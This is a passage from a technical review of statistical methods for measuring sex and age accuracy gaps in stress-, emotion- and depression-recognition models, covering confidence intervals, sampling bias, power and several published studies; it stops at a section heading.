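Disparate impact does not take into account who is actually stressed. A perfect model would call 60 of the women and 40 of the men stressed, a ratio of 1.5, and would fail the 0.80 to 1.20 test. Calling 50 of each group stressed would give a ratio of 1, but the model would then have to miss ten stressed women and wrongly flag ten calm men. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would also fail, with a ratio of 1.27. Kleinberg and colleagues say that equal average predictions are often "neither feasible nor desirable" in risk assessment, and one of their example settings is medical conditions that are more common in some groups than in others.

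The main argument for disparate impact is that it needs no labels. If the labels are biased, sensitivity and predictive value are biased too, but disparate impact still shows how differently the model treats the two sexes. A company can also calculate it from ordinary use, where nobody knows who is really stressed. A ratio of 2.1 is best treated as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model is wrong. The model can also be wrong when the ratio is 1.

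Petersen and colleagues discuss a better criterion for when places are limited, such as counselling appointments. Under this criterion, each group's share of the people selected should match its share of the people who need help. In the example, women are 60 of the 100 stressed people and 68 of the 100 people flagged, so they would get somewhat more than their share of the appointments.

### Which measures suit which use

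Screening is meant to find people who need help, so the most important comparison is sensitivity, summarised by the equal opportunity difference. Negative predictive value can't replace sensitivity, because in the example it is almost the same for women and men, although the model misses 14 of 40 stressed men and only 6 of 60 stressed women. Screening also needs a limit on false positives in each group, since a model could reach 100% sensitivity by labelling everyone as stressed.

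Alerts go out repeatedly to people who are mostly calm, so false alarms matter more. With the rates in the example, 20 calm readings a week would produce seven false alarms on average for a woman and two for a man. Positive predictive value shows how far a user can trust an alert, but it has to be recalculated for the base rate in daily life. If only 10% of readings come from stressed moments, it falls from its laboratory value of 79% to 22% for women, and from 81% to 42% for men, so women would have more reason to ignore their alerts.

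In self-monitoring, people mostly compare their own scores over time. A model that always rates a man one point too low can still show him that this week was worse than last week. It is therefore useful to test whether each person's score rises and falls with their stress, which researchers can do by correlating predicted and reported stress within each participant and then averaging by group. Calibration and mean signed error matter once the app attaches a meaning to the number, such as by labelling anything below 3 as healthy. If scores ran a point too low for women, some women whose stress was above that cutoff would be wrongly labelled healthy.

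## How much a small test can show about a gap between groups

Any measured gap between groups depends partly on who happened to be in the test. For the speaking task, the StressID subset that Shelke and colleagues used has one clip each from 28 stressed men, nine stressed women, 12 unstressed men and four unstressed women. If a model's prediction changes for one stressed woman, women's sensitivity moves by 11 percentage points. If it changes for one unstressed woman, their false positive rate moves by 25 points. For men, the same changes move sensitivity by about four points and the false positive rate by about eight.

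A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of samples. For a proportion measured on few people, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If a model detects a share p of n stressed people, then with z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

If the model detects seven of the nine stressed women, its measured sensitivity for women is 78%, with an interval from 45% to 94%. The model could therefore be missing anywhere from 6% to 55% of stressed women. If it detects 21 of the 28 stressed men, its measured sensitivity for men is 75%, with an interval from 57% to 87%. If it wrongly flags one of the four unstressed women, the interval for women's false positive rate runs from 5% to 70%.

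### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 75% for both women and men. The variance of a sensitivity measured on n people is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate groups add up:

variance of the gap = 0.75 × 0.25 × (1/9 + 1/28) = 0.0275

The standard deviation of the measured gap (women minus men) is the square root of the variance, 16.6 points. The gap roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, and values on a bell curve lie an average of √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations from the centre. The expected absolute gap is therefore 0.80 × 16.6, or about 13 points, even though everyone in the subset is tested and the model treats women and men identically. A calculation using the exact probability of every possible result gives the same answer. A gap of 20 points or more in either direction would occur in 23% of such tests.

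Chance produces larger gaps in false positive rates because there are fewer unstressed people. If the true false positive rate is 20% in both groups, the average chance gap is 18 points. The equalized odds gap, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, would then be about 16 points even for a model whose true error rates are the same in both groups.

### Why absolute gaps are biased upward

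The equal opportunity difference is the absolute value of the gap, regardless of which group did better, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. If the signed gap is +15 and −15 equally often, it averages zero, but its absolute value averages 15. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average. The measure exaggerates the gap most when the true gap is small, as these figures for the 28 men and nine women show, with men's true sensitivity held at 75% and women's lowered.

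| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points |
| 10 points | 16 points |
| 20 points | 23 points |
| 30 points | 31 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in models that serve many groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups and tested six common measures of inequality, including the difference between the best and worst group. All six were too high on average, and in their simulation the excess grew as the groups became smaller. Accuracy could therefore look more unequal across ten-year age bands than between the sexes only because the age groups are smaller.

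For one summary, the variance of performance across groups, they derive the excess exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

The correction estimates the last term and subtracts it. With two groups, this amounts to subtracting both groups' sampling variances from the squared gap. If a model detects 21 of 28 stressed men and 5 of 9 stressed women, the measured gap is 19 percentage points and the corrected gap, after taking the square root, is 6. If it detects 6 of the 9 women, the corrected squared gap is negative, and Lum and colleagues would replace it with zero.

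#### Why bootstrapping does not remove the bias

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. It seems a natural way to put an interval around a gap, but it adds a second layer of chance. The original sample is scattered around the truth, and each new sample is scattered around the original. Lum and colleagues show that for a group of n people with true rate μ, the variance of a resampled rate is

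2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is nearly double the ordinary sampling variance. Subtracting the ordinary amount therefore leaves almost as much excess as there was at the start. In a simulation with 100 groups that all had the same true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, with or without that single correction. Subtracting the full amount, which they call double correction, raised coverage to over 99%. When groups differed in both size and performance, the three methods covered the truth 10%, 60% and 93% of the time.

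They also tested an income classifier on US census data by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

An absolute gap between two groups has the same problem in an extreme form. With nine women and 28 men, the two sensitivities can be equal only if both are 0% or both are 100%. Almost every resample therefore gives a gap above zero, so the interval will exclude zero even for a fair model. With two groups, the simple fix is to bootstrap the signed difference, women's sensitivity minus men's.

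### Repeated clips

The calculations so far assume one clip per person. When people supply several, the variance has to be multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of clips divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per person and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on clips from the same person.

The dataset of Gkikas and colleagues has 34 women and 24 men who each did six stressful tasks, which gives 204 stressed clips of women and 144 of men if no recordings are missing. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in both groups. Treating clips as independent gives a 95% margin of ±8.5 points on the gap. If ρ, the correlation between results on clips of the same person, is 0.3, the design effect is 2.5 and the margin grows by a factor of √2.5 to ±13.5 points. A measured gap of 10 points would therefore be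 significant only if the clips were treated as independent.

As the number of clips per person, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit, the number of people divided by ρ. *Human Stress Assessment* (2022), a review of the field, describes speech-under-stress databases with 16,000 voice samples from 32 speakers, 13 of them women. With ρ at 0.3, those samples are equivalent to about 106 independent ones, and more recordings of the same speakers could not raise the women's effective sample size above 43. The VERBIO dataset has fewer recordings per person. *FEEL* (2026), a comparison of emotion and stress datasets, counts 344 speaking sessions from the 49 participants with usable data, which would be equivalent to about 122 independent sessions at the same ρ.

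The difficulty is that nobody knows ρ in advance, and it can differ between women and men. Resampling whole participants avoids having to estimate it:

1. Draw 34 women at random from the 34, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the 24 men.
2. Include every clip of each participant drawn, and include them twice if the participant was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the sensitivity of each group and subtract one from the other, keeping the sign.
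4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling clips instead of people would give a margin of roughly ±8.5 points, which is too narrow. But resampling people is also unreliable when a group is very small. If a model detects stress in all nine women in the StressID subset, every resample also gives 100%, so the women appear to add no uncertainty to the estimated gap.

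### Repeated training runs

Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting values, so the same design can produce different models. Many papers report the mean and standard deviation of a few training runs, such as 0.06 ± 0.09. The standard deviation describes how much the result varies between runs, though it is easily mistaken for the margin of a confidence interval. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the mean, which still leaves out the uncertainty from testing only a sample of people.

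If every run uses the same test participants, then approximately:

variance of the average gap = training variance / number of runs + test-sample variance

Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 9 points and the choice of test participants contributes 17. The combined standard deviation is 19 points for one training run, 17.5 for the average of five runs, and still 17 for the average of a hundred. Reducing it further requires testing more women.

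Shelke and colleagues report their gaps as a mean ± standard deviation. For FairM2S, their fairness-aware model, one equal opportunity difference on StressID is 0.062 ± 0.088. All their StressID results are consistent with a test set of 16 people that included eight stressed men and three stressed women. On such a test set, a model with 75% sensitivity for both sexes would show an average gap of 24 percentage points by chance. The reported mean and standard deviation match what two runs would give if one had no gap and the other missed only one of the eight stressed men, although the paper describes five runs. Whether there were two runs or five, the standard deviation does not show how much the gap would change with three different stressed women.

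Changing the split between runs captures only some of the missing uncertainty, since every split draws on the same few people.

### How many people a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of stressed people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

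The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a sensitivity of 75% in one group against 65% in the other:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 325

If half of all participants are stressed, the study needs 650 women and 650 men. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 unstressed people per group.

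Real datasets are far smaller. The table assumes a sensitivity near 75%. For the dataset of Gkikas and colleagues, it includes all six stressful clips per person and assumes a ρ of 0.3.

| Test data | Stressed women | Stressed men | Average chance gap | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StressID, speaking task | 9 | 28 | 13 points | 46 points |
| SAVSD | 21 | 45 | 9 points | 32 points |
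| AVD | 20 | 35 | 10 points | 34 points |
| The three above combined | 50 | 108 | 6 points | 21 points |
| MUPA²S | 34 | 24 | 6 points | 21 points |
| Size from the formula | 325 | 325 | 3 points | 10 points |

Combining the first three datasets would also mix three different stress labels, so the 21-point figure in that row is optimistic. All the rows assume that every participant is tested, and a study that tests only a held-out fifth of its participants has much less power.

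With the StressID numbers, a true gap of 10 points would be significant only about 9% of the time, only slightly more often than if there were no gap. The estimated gap has to reach about 35 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of a 10-point gap would be at least three times too large.

A small test can still reveal a very large gap. If a model detects stress in 25 of 28 stressed men but only 5 of 9 stressed women, the detection rates differ by 34 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be by chance, gives a p-value of 0.045.

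Two case studies by Petersen and colleagues, neither about stress, suggest roughly how many test cases are needed to compare groups. The first predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia, using 4,652 cases with at least 100 test cases per group, and the uncertainty was too large for reliable statements about fairness in small groups. The second predicted depression from a national registry, with at least 2,000 test cases per group, and could show that the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. Petersen and colleagues conclude that representing groups broadly matters at least as much in test data as in training data.

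### Intervals and tests for small groups

#### Exact intervals

For seven detections out of nine, the Clopper–Pearson interval, usually called exact, excludes true sensitivities so low that seven or more detections would have less than a 2.5% chance, and those so high that seven or fewer would. It runs from 40% to 97%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval, because the method guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size. It assumes that the people are independent and that each contributes one clip.

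Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting such an interval for each group instead of a single gap, so that expert readers can judge what difference matters. This is a good default, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. A formal comparison therefore still needs an interval for the difference.

#### Bernstein bounds

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposed a method for language systems that avoids the bell-curve approximation. Applied to sensitivity, it gives each stressed person a contribution, which is zero if the model detected the stress. If the model missed it, the contribution is 1 divided by the share of the sample in that person's group, with a plus sign for women and a minus sign for men. The average contribution estimates the gap in missed cases. Bernstein's inequality then limits how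 far this average is likely to be from the truth:

P(error greater than t) ≤ 2 × exp[−n t² / (2σ² + 2t/(3γ))]

Here n is the total number of stressed people in the two groups, γ is the smaller group's share of them, and σ² is the variance of the contributions. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% margin.

The Bernstein bound assumes independent people, known group shares and a variance that is known or safely overestimated. It is also very cautious. Ethayarajh calculated that establishing a measured gap of five points takes 11,903 examples, assuming the highest possible variance and groups of equal size. The same formula gives about 3,000 for a gap of ten points. In trials on language data, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time, even with 100 examples, so they were wider than necessary. For the 37 stressed people in the StressID subset, with the variance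 set for a sensitivity of 75%, the margin is ±67 points, compared with ±33 from the bell-curve approximation. The bound is therefore more useful for large datasets where wrongly calling a system biased would be harmful than for a typical stress study.

#### The size-adaptive test

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, combine one method for large groups with another for small ones. They developed it mainly for differences in the share of positive predictions and extended it to sensitivity, where it works like this:

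1. Count the stressed women the model detected, the stressed women it missed, and the same for men.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use the Wald interval, which is the measured gap ± 1.96 standard errors.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of what was plausible beforehand. The default is a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to each count.
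4. Draw many sets of true rates that are plausible given those counts (from a Dirichlet distribution), calculate the gap for each set, and take the middle 95% as the interval.
5. Conclude that there is a gap only if the interval excludes zero.

Using a Bayesian interval instead of the Wald formula matters most when a small group has a perfect or very low score. Suppose a model detects all nine stressed women and 21 of the 28 stressed men. The Wald formula estimates the women's variance as 1 × 0 / 9, or zero, as if the model's sensitivity for women were known to be exactly 100%. Its interval for the 25-point gap runs from 9 to 41 points, which excludes zero. The Bayesian interval runs from −8 to +38 points, with a 7% probability that the model is less sensitive to women. The gap is also not significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.16).

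Like the Wald formula, bootstrapping can give an interval that is much too narrow when a group is very small. For a group of two people in census data, Ferrara and colleagues found that both methods gave an interval of −20 to −19 points, while the Bayesian interval with a flat prior was −19 to +49 points.

At a sensitivity of 75%, a study needs about 120 stressed women to produce 30 missed cases, so every real dataset in the table above would require the Bayesian branch. With nine real women, the prior's two imaginary ones supply two-elevenths of the information about women's sensitivity. A prior based on earlier studies can narrow the interval, but if those studies recorded mostly men, it may also carry over their bias.

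Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant, which they call the "no-power" zone. If a model gives a negative prediction to 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it gets fewer positive predictions, even if every member gets a negative one. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest detectable disparity the resolution limit of a fairness audit. Calculating this limit before collecting data would save some studies from making a comparison that cannot detect a gap.

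#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average, by more when the group's own data are noisier:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the group's sampling variance and τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups. If a model detects stress in five of nine stressed women (56%) and 26 of all 37 stressed people (70%), the women's estimate becomes 69% when τ is 5 points and 63% when τ is 15 points. Two groups are too few to estimate τ, so with only women and men the value assumed for τ largely determines the result. The method works better with many groups, such as several age bands for each sex across several datasets. Even then it can hide a real problem, because it moves an under-represented group's estimate towards the majority's.

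Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information in a different way, for clinical risk models. They write a group's error rate as the overall error rate multiplied by a ratio, and estimate parts of that ratio using everyone's data. They can also use outside records that contain no predictions or outcomes, giving these records less weight the more they differ from the study's own. In simulations, this reduced the variance and produced an estimate for every group with as few as 100 people, while the earlier method sometimes could not produce one.

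The method assumes that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the measured characteristics are known. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their results were robust in simulations where this assumption failed. The assumption is likely to fail in stress recognition, because women and men who look and sound the same may still differ in how readily they report stress. The method would therefore be an unsafe basis for declaring a stress model fair.

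### A non-significant gap is not evidence of fairness

If a model detects stress in seven of nine stressed women and 21 of 28 stressed men, its detection rate is about three points higher for women, a difference that is far from statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the difference, calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals, runs from 32 points lower for women to 27 points higher, so the test can't rule out a large gap in either direction.

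Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain this as a choice about the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" presumes the opposite. Both use the same range for each group:

measured rate ± 1.64 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For the model above, the range is 55% to just over 100% for women and 62% to 88% for men. A value over 100% is impossible and shows that the approximation is poor for nine people. The optimist takes the lower of the two upper limits and accepts the model as fair up to a sensitivity of 88%, while the pessimist takes the lower of the two lower limits and accepts it only up to 55%. The optimist's cap comes from the men's range because the women's data are too sparse to lower it.

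This creates a bad incentive, because a company that tests fewer women is less likely to find a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues did not find that sparse data led to better scores on the optimist's measure in their experiments on benchmark datasets, where more data usually also improved the models. But the incentive remains for a company that has finished training its model and is only deciding how many people to test.

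Their approach asks whether each group gets good enough performance, not whether groups get equal performance. For equality, the corresponding method is an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, state the largest tolerable gap, such as 10 points.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the gap, keeping its sign. (This is the same as two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)
3. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10.

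With this test, small samples make it harder to declare a model fair. If the true sensitivity is 75% in both groups, a study needs about 320 stressed people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point limit on the gap, and about 1,285 with a 5-point limit. In the StressID subset, the 90% interval would be about ±27 points even if the measured gap were zero, so no model could pass with a 10-point limit.

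How large an accuracy gap is tolerable is a judgement about harm that can't be made from statistics alone. A screening service that sends people to a doctor might need a stricter limit than an app that suggests a breathing exercise. The choice of limit needs a public justification, because a developer could set it at 30 percentage points and pass easily.

Fixed thresholds can still mislead if they ignore uncertainty. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, calculated a disparate impact of 0.77 by national origin in a German credit dataset. This is below the common threshold of 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.68 to 0.87, includes 0.80. The interval is wider for the speaking task of StressID, where a model that reproduced every label would have a disparate impact of 0.99, with an interval of about 0.65 to 1.50.

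### Many groups and many measures

A study that compares women with men and three age bands with each other makes four comparisons. With accuracy, sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC for each, that becomes 16 tests. If the tests were independent and the model perfectly fair, the chance of at least one significant gap would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

Measures calculated on the same people are correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for independent tests, but still far above 5%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16 tests the level becomes 0.003, and the sample needed to detect a gap between 75% and 65% rises from 325 to about 600 stressed people per group. Testing combined groups, such as women over 50, adds tests and makes each group smaller.

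Choosing the model with the smallest gap can also make it look fairer than it is. Suppose a developer tests six equally fair models on the StressID subset and picks the one with the smallest gap in sensitivity. Chance alone would give each model an average gap of 13 points, but if the gaps were independent, the smallest of the six would average only about 3. The effect is usually weaker because models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors. Still, the developer could easily credit the small gap to the model's design. Testing the chosen model on new participants would show whether the small gap was luck.

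Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can choose whichever measure gives the most convenient answer, and they ask for all tested measures to be reported. It also helps to choose the most important comparison in advance, so that it can be tested at the full 5% significance level. For a screening tool, this might be the difference in sensitivity between women and men. The other comparisons can suggest what to test in the next study.

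## Differences in accuracy measured across sex and age

The evidence on stress itself is limited. Shelke and colleagues report gender gaps, but their StressID results are consistent with a test set containing only three stressed women. Most measured differences come from research on emotion, depression and cognitive impairment. Those systems use the same kinds of recordings and often the same software as stress recognition, so their failures are a reason to check for similar gaps in stress recognition, but they don't establish that such gaps exist.

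### A stress study with 55 women and 14 men

Rupp, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use*, filmed 69 adults during a four-day training course meant to reduce stress. Fifty-five were women, and 62 were university students. Participants read statements on a smartphone, such as "I always have to be perfect", and responded with facial expressions of negative or positive emotions. OpenFace measured the expressions, and two models used the measurements to predict how stressed each person had reported feeling. In five-fold cross-validation, the better model's predictions of current stress, on a scale from 0 to 10, were off by 1.32 points on average. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average error of 0.35 for the same rating, without explaining the difference.)

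Rupp and colleagues did not report errors by gender. They think the imbalance is unlikely to have affected their results, partly because earlier research found that women and men differ in how often they show emotions but not in how they show them. However, one study found that women pull up the corners of the mouth slightly more strongly than men when happy.

They also argue that everyone was told to make the same expressions. But their experimental groups practised different negative emotions, and the experimenter told participants to make each expression as they normally would, with their usual intensity. So any difference between women's and men's usual expressions could still have appeared on video.

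Their last argument is that women and men did not differ significantly in stress at the start, but with 14 men, this was a weak test. On the questionnaire about the past week, which is scored from 0 to 40, the published statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from almost 3 points in one direction to more than 4 in the other. Even if women and men were equally stressed, a model could still predict stress less accurately from men's faces than from women's.

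The overall error could hide a large gap. If the average error were 1.1 points for women and 2.2 for men, the average over all 69 people would still be 1.32. The study had enough data to check for a gap that large. The variance of the absolute errors equals the mean squared error minus the square of the mean absolute error:

2.31 − 1.32² ≈ 0.57

This gives a standard deviation of 0.75 points. With one prediction per person and similar variation in both groups, the 95% margin on the gap would be

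1.96 × 0.75 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.44 points

Rupp and colleagues could therefore have ruled out a doubling of the error for men, but not a gap of 0.3 points. Without that comparison, their view that the imbalance mattered little is an assumption. They do recommend that future studies explore gender differences. They could not have done a similar check for age with their data, since the mean age was 21.

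### Emotion in the voice

The broadest comparison for speech is from 2024, so it describes an earlier generation of models. Lin, Wu and colleagues, in *Emo-bias*, trained 96 emotion classifiers, combining 15 pretrained speech models and one set of conventional features with six datasets. They measured performance with the F1 score, which ignores true negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The table shows the average gap in percentage points, women's F1 minus men's.

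| Dataset | Language | All emotions | Largest gap in favour of women | Largest gap in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | Mandarin | +1.7 | Happiness, +29.2 | Neutral, −25.4 |
| CREMA-D | English | +2.5 | Happiness, +9.1 | Disgust, −4.0 |
| IEMOCAP | English | +1.7 | Happiness, +7.0 | Neutral, −4.5 |
| MSP-Improv | English | +1.3 | Sadness, +9.3 | Neutral, −6.1 |
| BIIC-NNIME | Mandarin | +1.0 | Surprise, +9.6 | Anger, −6.9 |
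| MSP-Podcast | English | −0.4 | Anger, +8.0 | Contempt, −8.7 |

The models did slightly better on women in five of the six datasets. The gaps for single emotions were much larger but partly cancelled out in the overall scores. Neutral speech may be the most relevant category for stress because it is the closest to calm. The models scored higher on men's neutral speech in every dataset except BIIC-NNIME, where the gap was close to zero. If stress models behave the same way, they might mistake calm women for stressed more often than calm men, but emotion data alone is not enough to tell.

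Some of these gaps may come from the F1 score itself, which depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a classifier detects happiness with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both women and men, but 20% of the women's clips are happy and only 10% of the men's. Its F1 score will be 0.62 for women and 0.44 for men, even though its error rates are the same for both.

Lin, Wu and colleagues found that the gaps tended to be larger for emotions whose frequency differed more between women and men in the training data. In MSP-Improv, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 depending on the model, although it rests on only four emotions. In MSP-Podcast, which has natural rather than acted speech, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.48. They conclude that the training data influence the bias. That is plausible, but if the test recordings have the same differences in frequency, some of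 the correlation comes from how the gaps are calculated. Reporting sensitivity and false positive rates by gender would separate this effect from the influence of the training data.

All nine models with detailed results on BIIC-Podcast had a gap of 27 to 30 points for happiness, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on the choice of model. But all nine were tested on the same speakers, and the gap might not appear with other speakers.

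### Emotion in the face

Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, tested two programs that detect facial action units: OpenFace, which Rupp and colleagues still used in work on stress in 2025, and NISL2020, which had come second in an international competition. Most of the datasets did not list ages, so four people estimated them from the images. The scores below are F1 averaged over several action units. The two programs had different test data, so scores can be compared only within a column.

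| Estimated age | People, OpenFace | F1, OpenFace | People, NISL2020 | F1, NISL2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 18 | 0.39 | 13 | 0.72 |
| 15–24 | 96 | 0.37 | 166 | 0.62 |
| 25–34 | 34 | 0.38 | 219 | 0.60 |
| 35–44 | 4 | 0.31 | 23 | 0.57 |
| 45–54 | 2 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 55–64 | 1 | 0.14 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 65–74 | 1 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 75–84 | none | | 1 | 0.22 |

Pahl and colleagues found that age was the strongest bias. NISL2020's score halved between the late thirties and the early fifties. The score for detecting the brow lowerer, the movement behind a frown, fell even further, from an F1 of 0.30 at ages 25–34 to 0.03 at 55–64. A stress system that relied on frowning could lose most of its signal in the older group.

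The older groups are tiny, however. OpenFace's score for ages 65–74 comes from 7,245 video frames of one person. Many of NISL2020's older test faces probably came from UNBC, a dataset of people with shoulder pain. Pahl and colleagues describe UNBC's images as low quality and most of its participants as over 35. NISL2020 scored 0.27 on UNBC and at least 0.38 on every other dataset. The low scores after 45 could therefore reflect low-quality images or expressions of pain as well as age.

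Pahl and colleagues did not test OpenFace on UNBC, so its results avoid this confounder, but they cover only four people over 45. A real age gap seems likely because ageing changes the face, but we cannot tell from these data how large it is.

NISL2020 did best on children under 15, even though only five of the 67 people in its training data for action units were that young. This result points to the importance of image quality, because almost all the children in the test came from one dataset with sharp images and careful labels.

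Accuracy was not consistently higher for either gender. OpenFace scored 0.35 on 73 women and 0.40 on 83 men, while NISL2020 scored 0.61 on 254 women and 0.55 on 191 men. On a dataset of acted expressions with 81 women and 37 men, NISL2020 was better at detecting men's muscle movements (0.61 against 0.56) but better at naming women's emotions (0.44 against 0.40). A stress study could therefore find higher accuracy for either gender, depending on which program it used and what the program measured.

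### Depression

Depression research has more comparisons by gender than stress research. In Hu and colleagues' DAIC-WOZ results, the largest gap in sensitivity was between five of seven depressed women detected and two of seven depressed men, and even that gap is not significant (p = 0.29 by Fisher's exact test).

#### Video diaries

Cheong and colleagues used a larger dataset, D-Vlog, with 639 YouTube video diaries by women and 322 by men. The share labelled depressed is almost the same for women (58%) and men (57%), so the base rate is unlikely to explain a gap in results. Their model was right on 64% of the test videos. The ratio of men's results to women's was 1.09 for both accuracy and sensitivity, within the accepted range of 0.80 to 1.20. If the test set had the same two-to-one mix as the full data, accuracy was about 62% for women and 68% for men. Even a test on all 961 videos would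 leave a margin of error of about ±6 points on that gap.

Their ratio for equalized odds was 1.84, which they interpret as strong bias in favour of men. It is unclear what this ratio measures. If it were men's false positive rate divided by women's, men would have higher rates of both true and false positives, and the model should have classified them as depressed more often than women. It did so less often, with a ratio of 0.92. The other ratios fit better with a lower false positive rate among men, which would indeed favour them. The two false positive rates, which would resolve the question, were not published.

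Results on D-Vlog were better for men, even though they were the smaller group. Cheong and colleagues suspect that cutting the videos to about ten minutes contributed to this, because it shortened 41% of the women's videos and 30% of the men's.

#### Groups of six

Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, divided their test participants by both age and gender. They held out 54 people (24 women and 30 men) from an extended version of DAIC-WOZ for testing. Their best model was 82% accurate. They compared groups using the normalised expected cost, which here is the model's error rate divided by the error rate of always guessing the more common label. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing that label.

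The published costs for several models together imply how many people in each group had the depressed label. These counts allow the best model's costs to be converted back into errors, averaged over ten training runs.

| Group | People | Labelled depressed | Normalised cost | Average errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Men under 30 | 7 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 14% |
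| Women 30–45 | 8 | 4 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 42% |
| Men 30–45 | 6 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 19% |
| Women over 45 | 10 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Men over 45 | 17 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 6% |

Among people under 30, the cost is twice as high for women as for men, but the difference amounts to one person. Estevez and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 for both values because all ten runs had the same number of errors. These standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from testing so few people, and Estevez and colleagues warn that small, unequal groups could have produced the differences.

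Among people over 45, the model does better for women by normalised cost but better for men by error rate. The error rate measures how often the model is wrong about someone in the group, and normalised cost measures how much it improves on a guess. Only two of the 17 older men had the depressed label, so guessing "not depressed" is already right for 88% of them, which leaves the model little to improve on.

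Overall accuracy was about 73% for women and 89% for men. This 16-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±21 points, so it could be due to chance. Always guessing "not depressed" would also have produced a 15-point gap, because 42% of the women and 27% of the men were labelled depressed. The normalised costs account for this difference in labels and are still lower for men (0.40) than for women (0.64), but they are based on fewer than ten errors in total. Sensitivity by gender would be more informative, but it would also be very uncertain with ten depressed women and eight depressed men.

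#### The United States and China

In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) compared an American dataset of 275 people with a Chinese one of 78. They trained seven kinds of model on every combination of voice, text and video, and kept the ratio of women to men the same across five folds. Their measure of unequal accuracy is an absolute difference, so it does not show for which gender the models were less accurate.

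The neural network's accuracy gap between genders averaged about 4 points in the American data and 5 in the Chinese data, across the seven combinations. If half the people in each dataset were women and the network were equally accurate for both genders, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of between 4 and 5 points in either country. Unequal numbers of men and women would make it larger.

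A clearer difference appeared in how often the models predicted depression from the voice. The seven models classified women as depressed 0.44 to 0.75 times as often as men in the Chinese data, and 0.81 to 1.00 times as often in the American data. Cameron and colleagues could not determine whether culture explained the difference between the datasets, because the Chinese participants answered a fixed set of clinical questions and the Americans had more casual conversations. A stress study comparing countries would have the same difficulty if each country used its own stress task.

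#### Remote interviews

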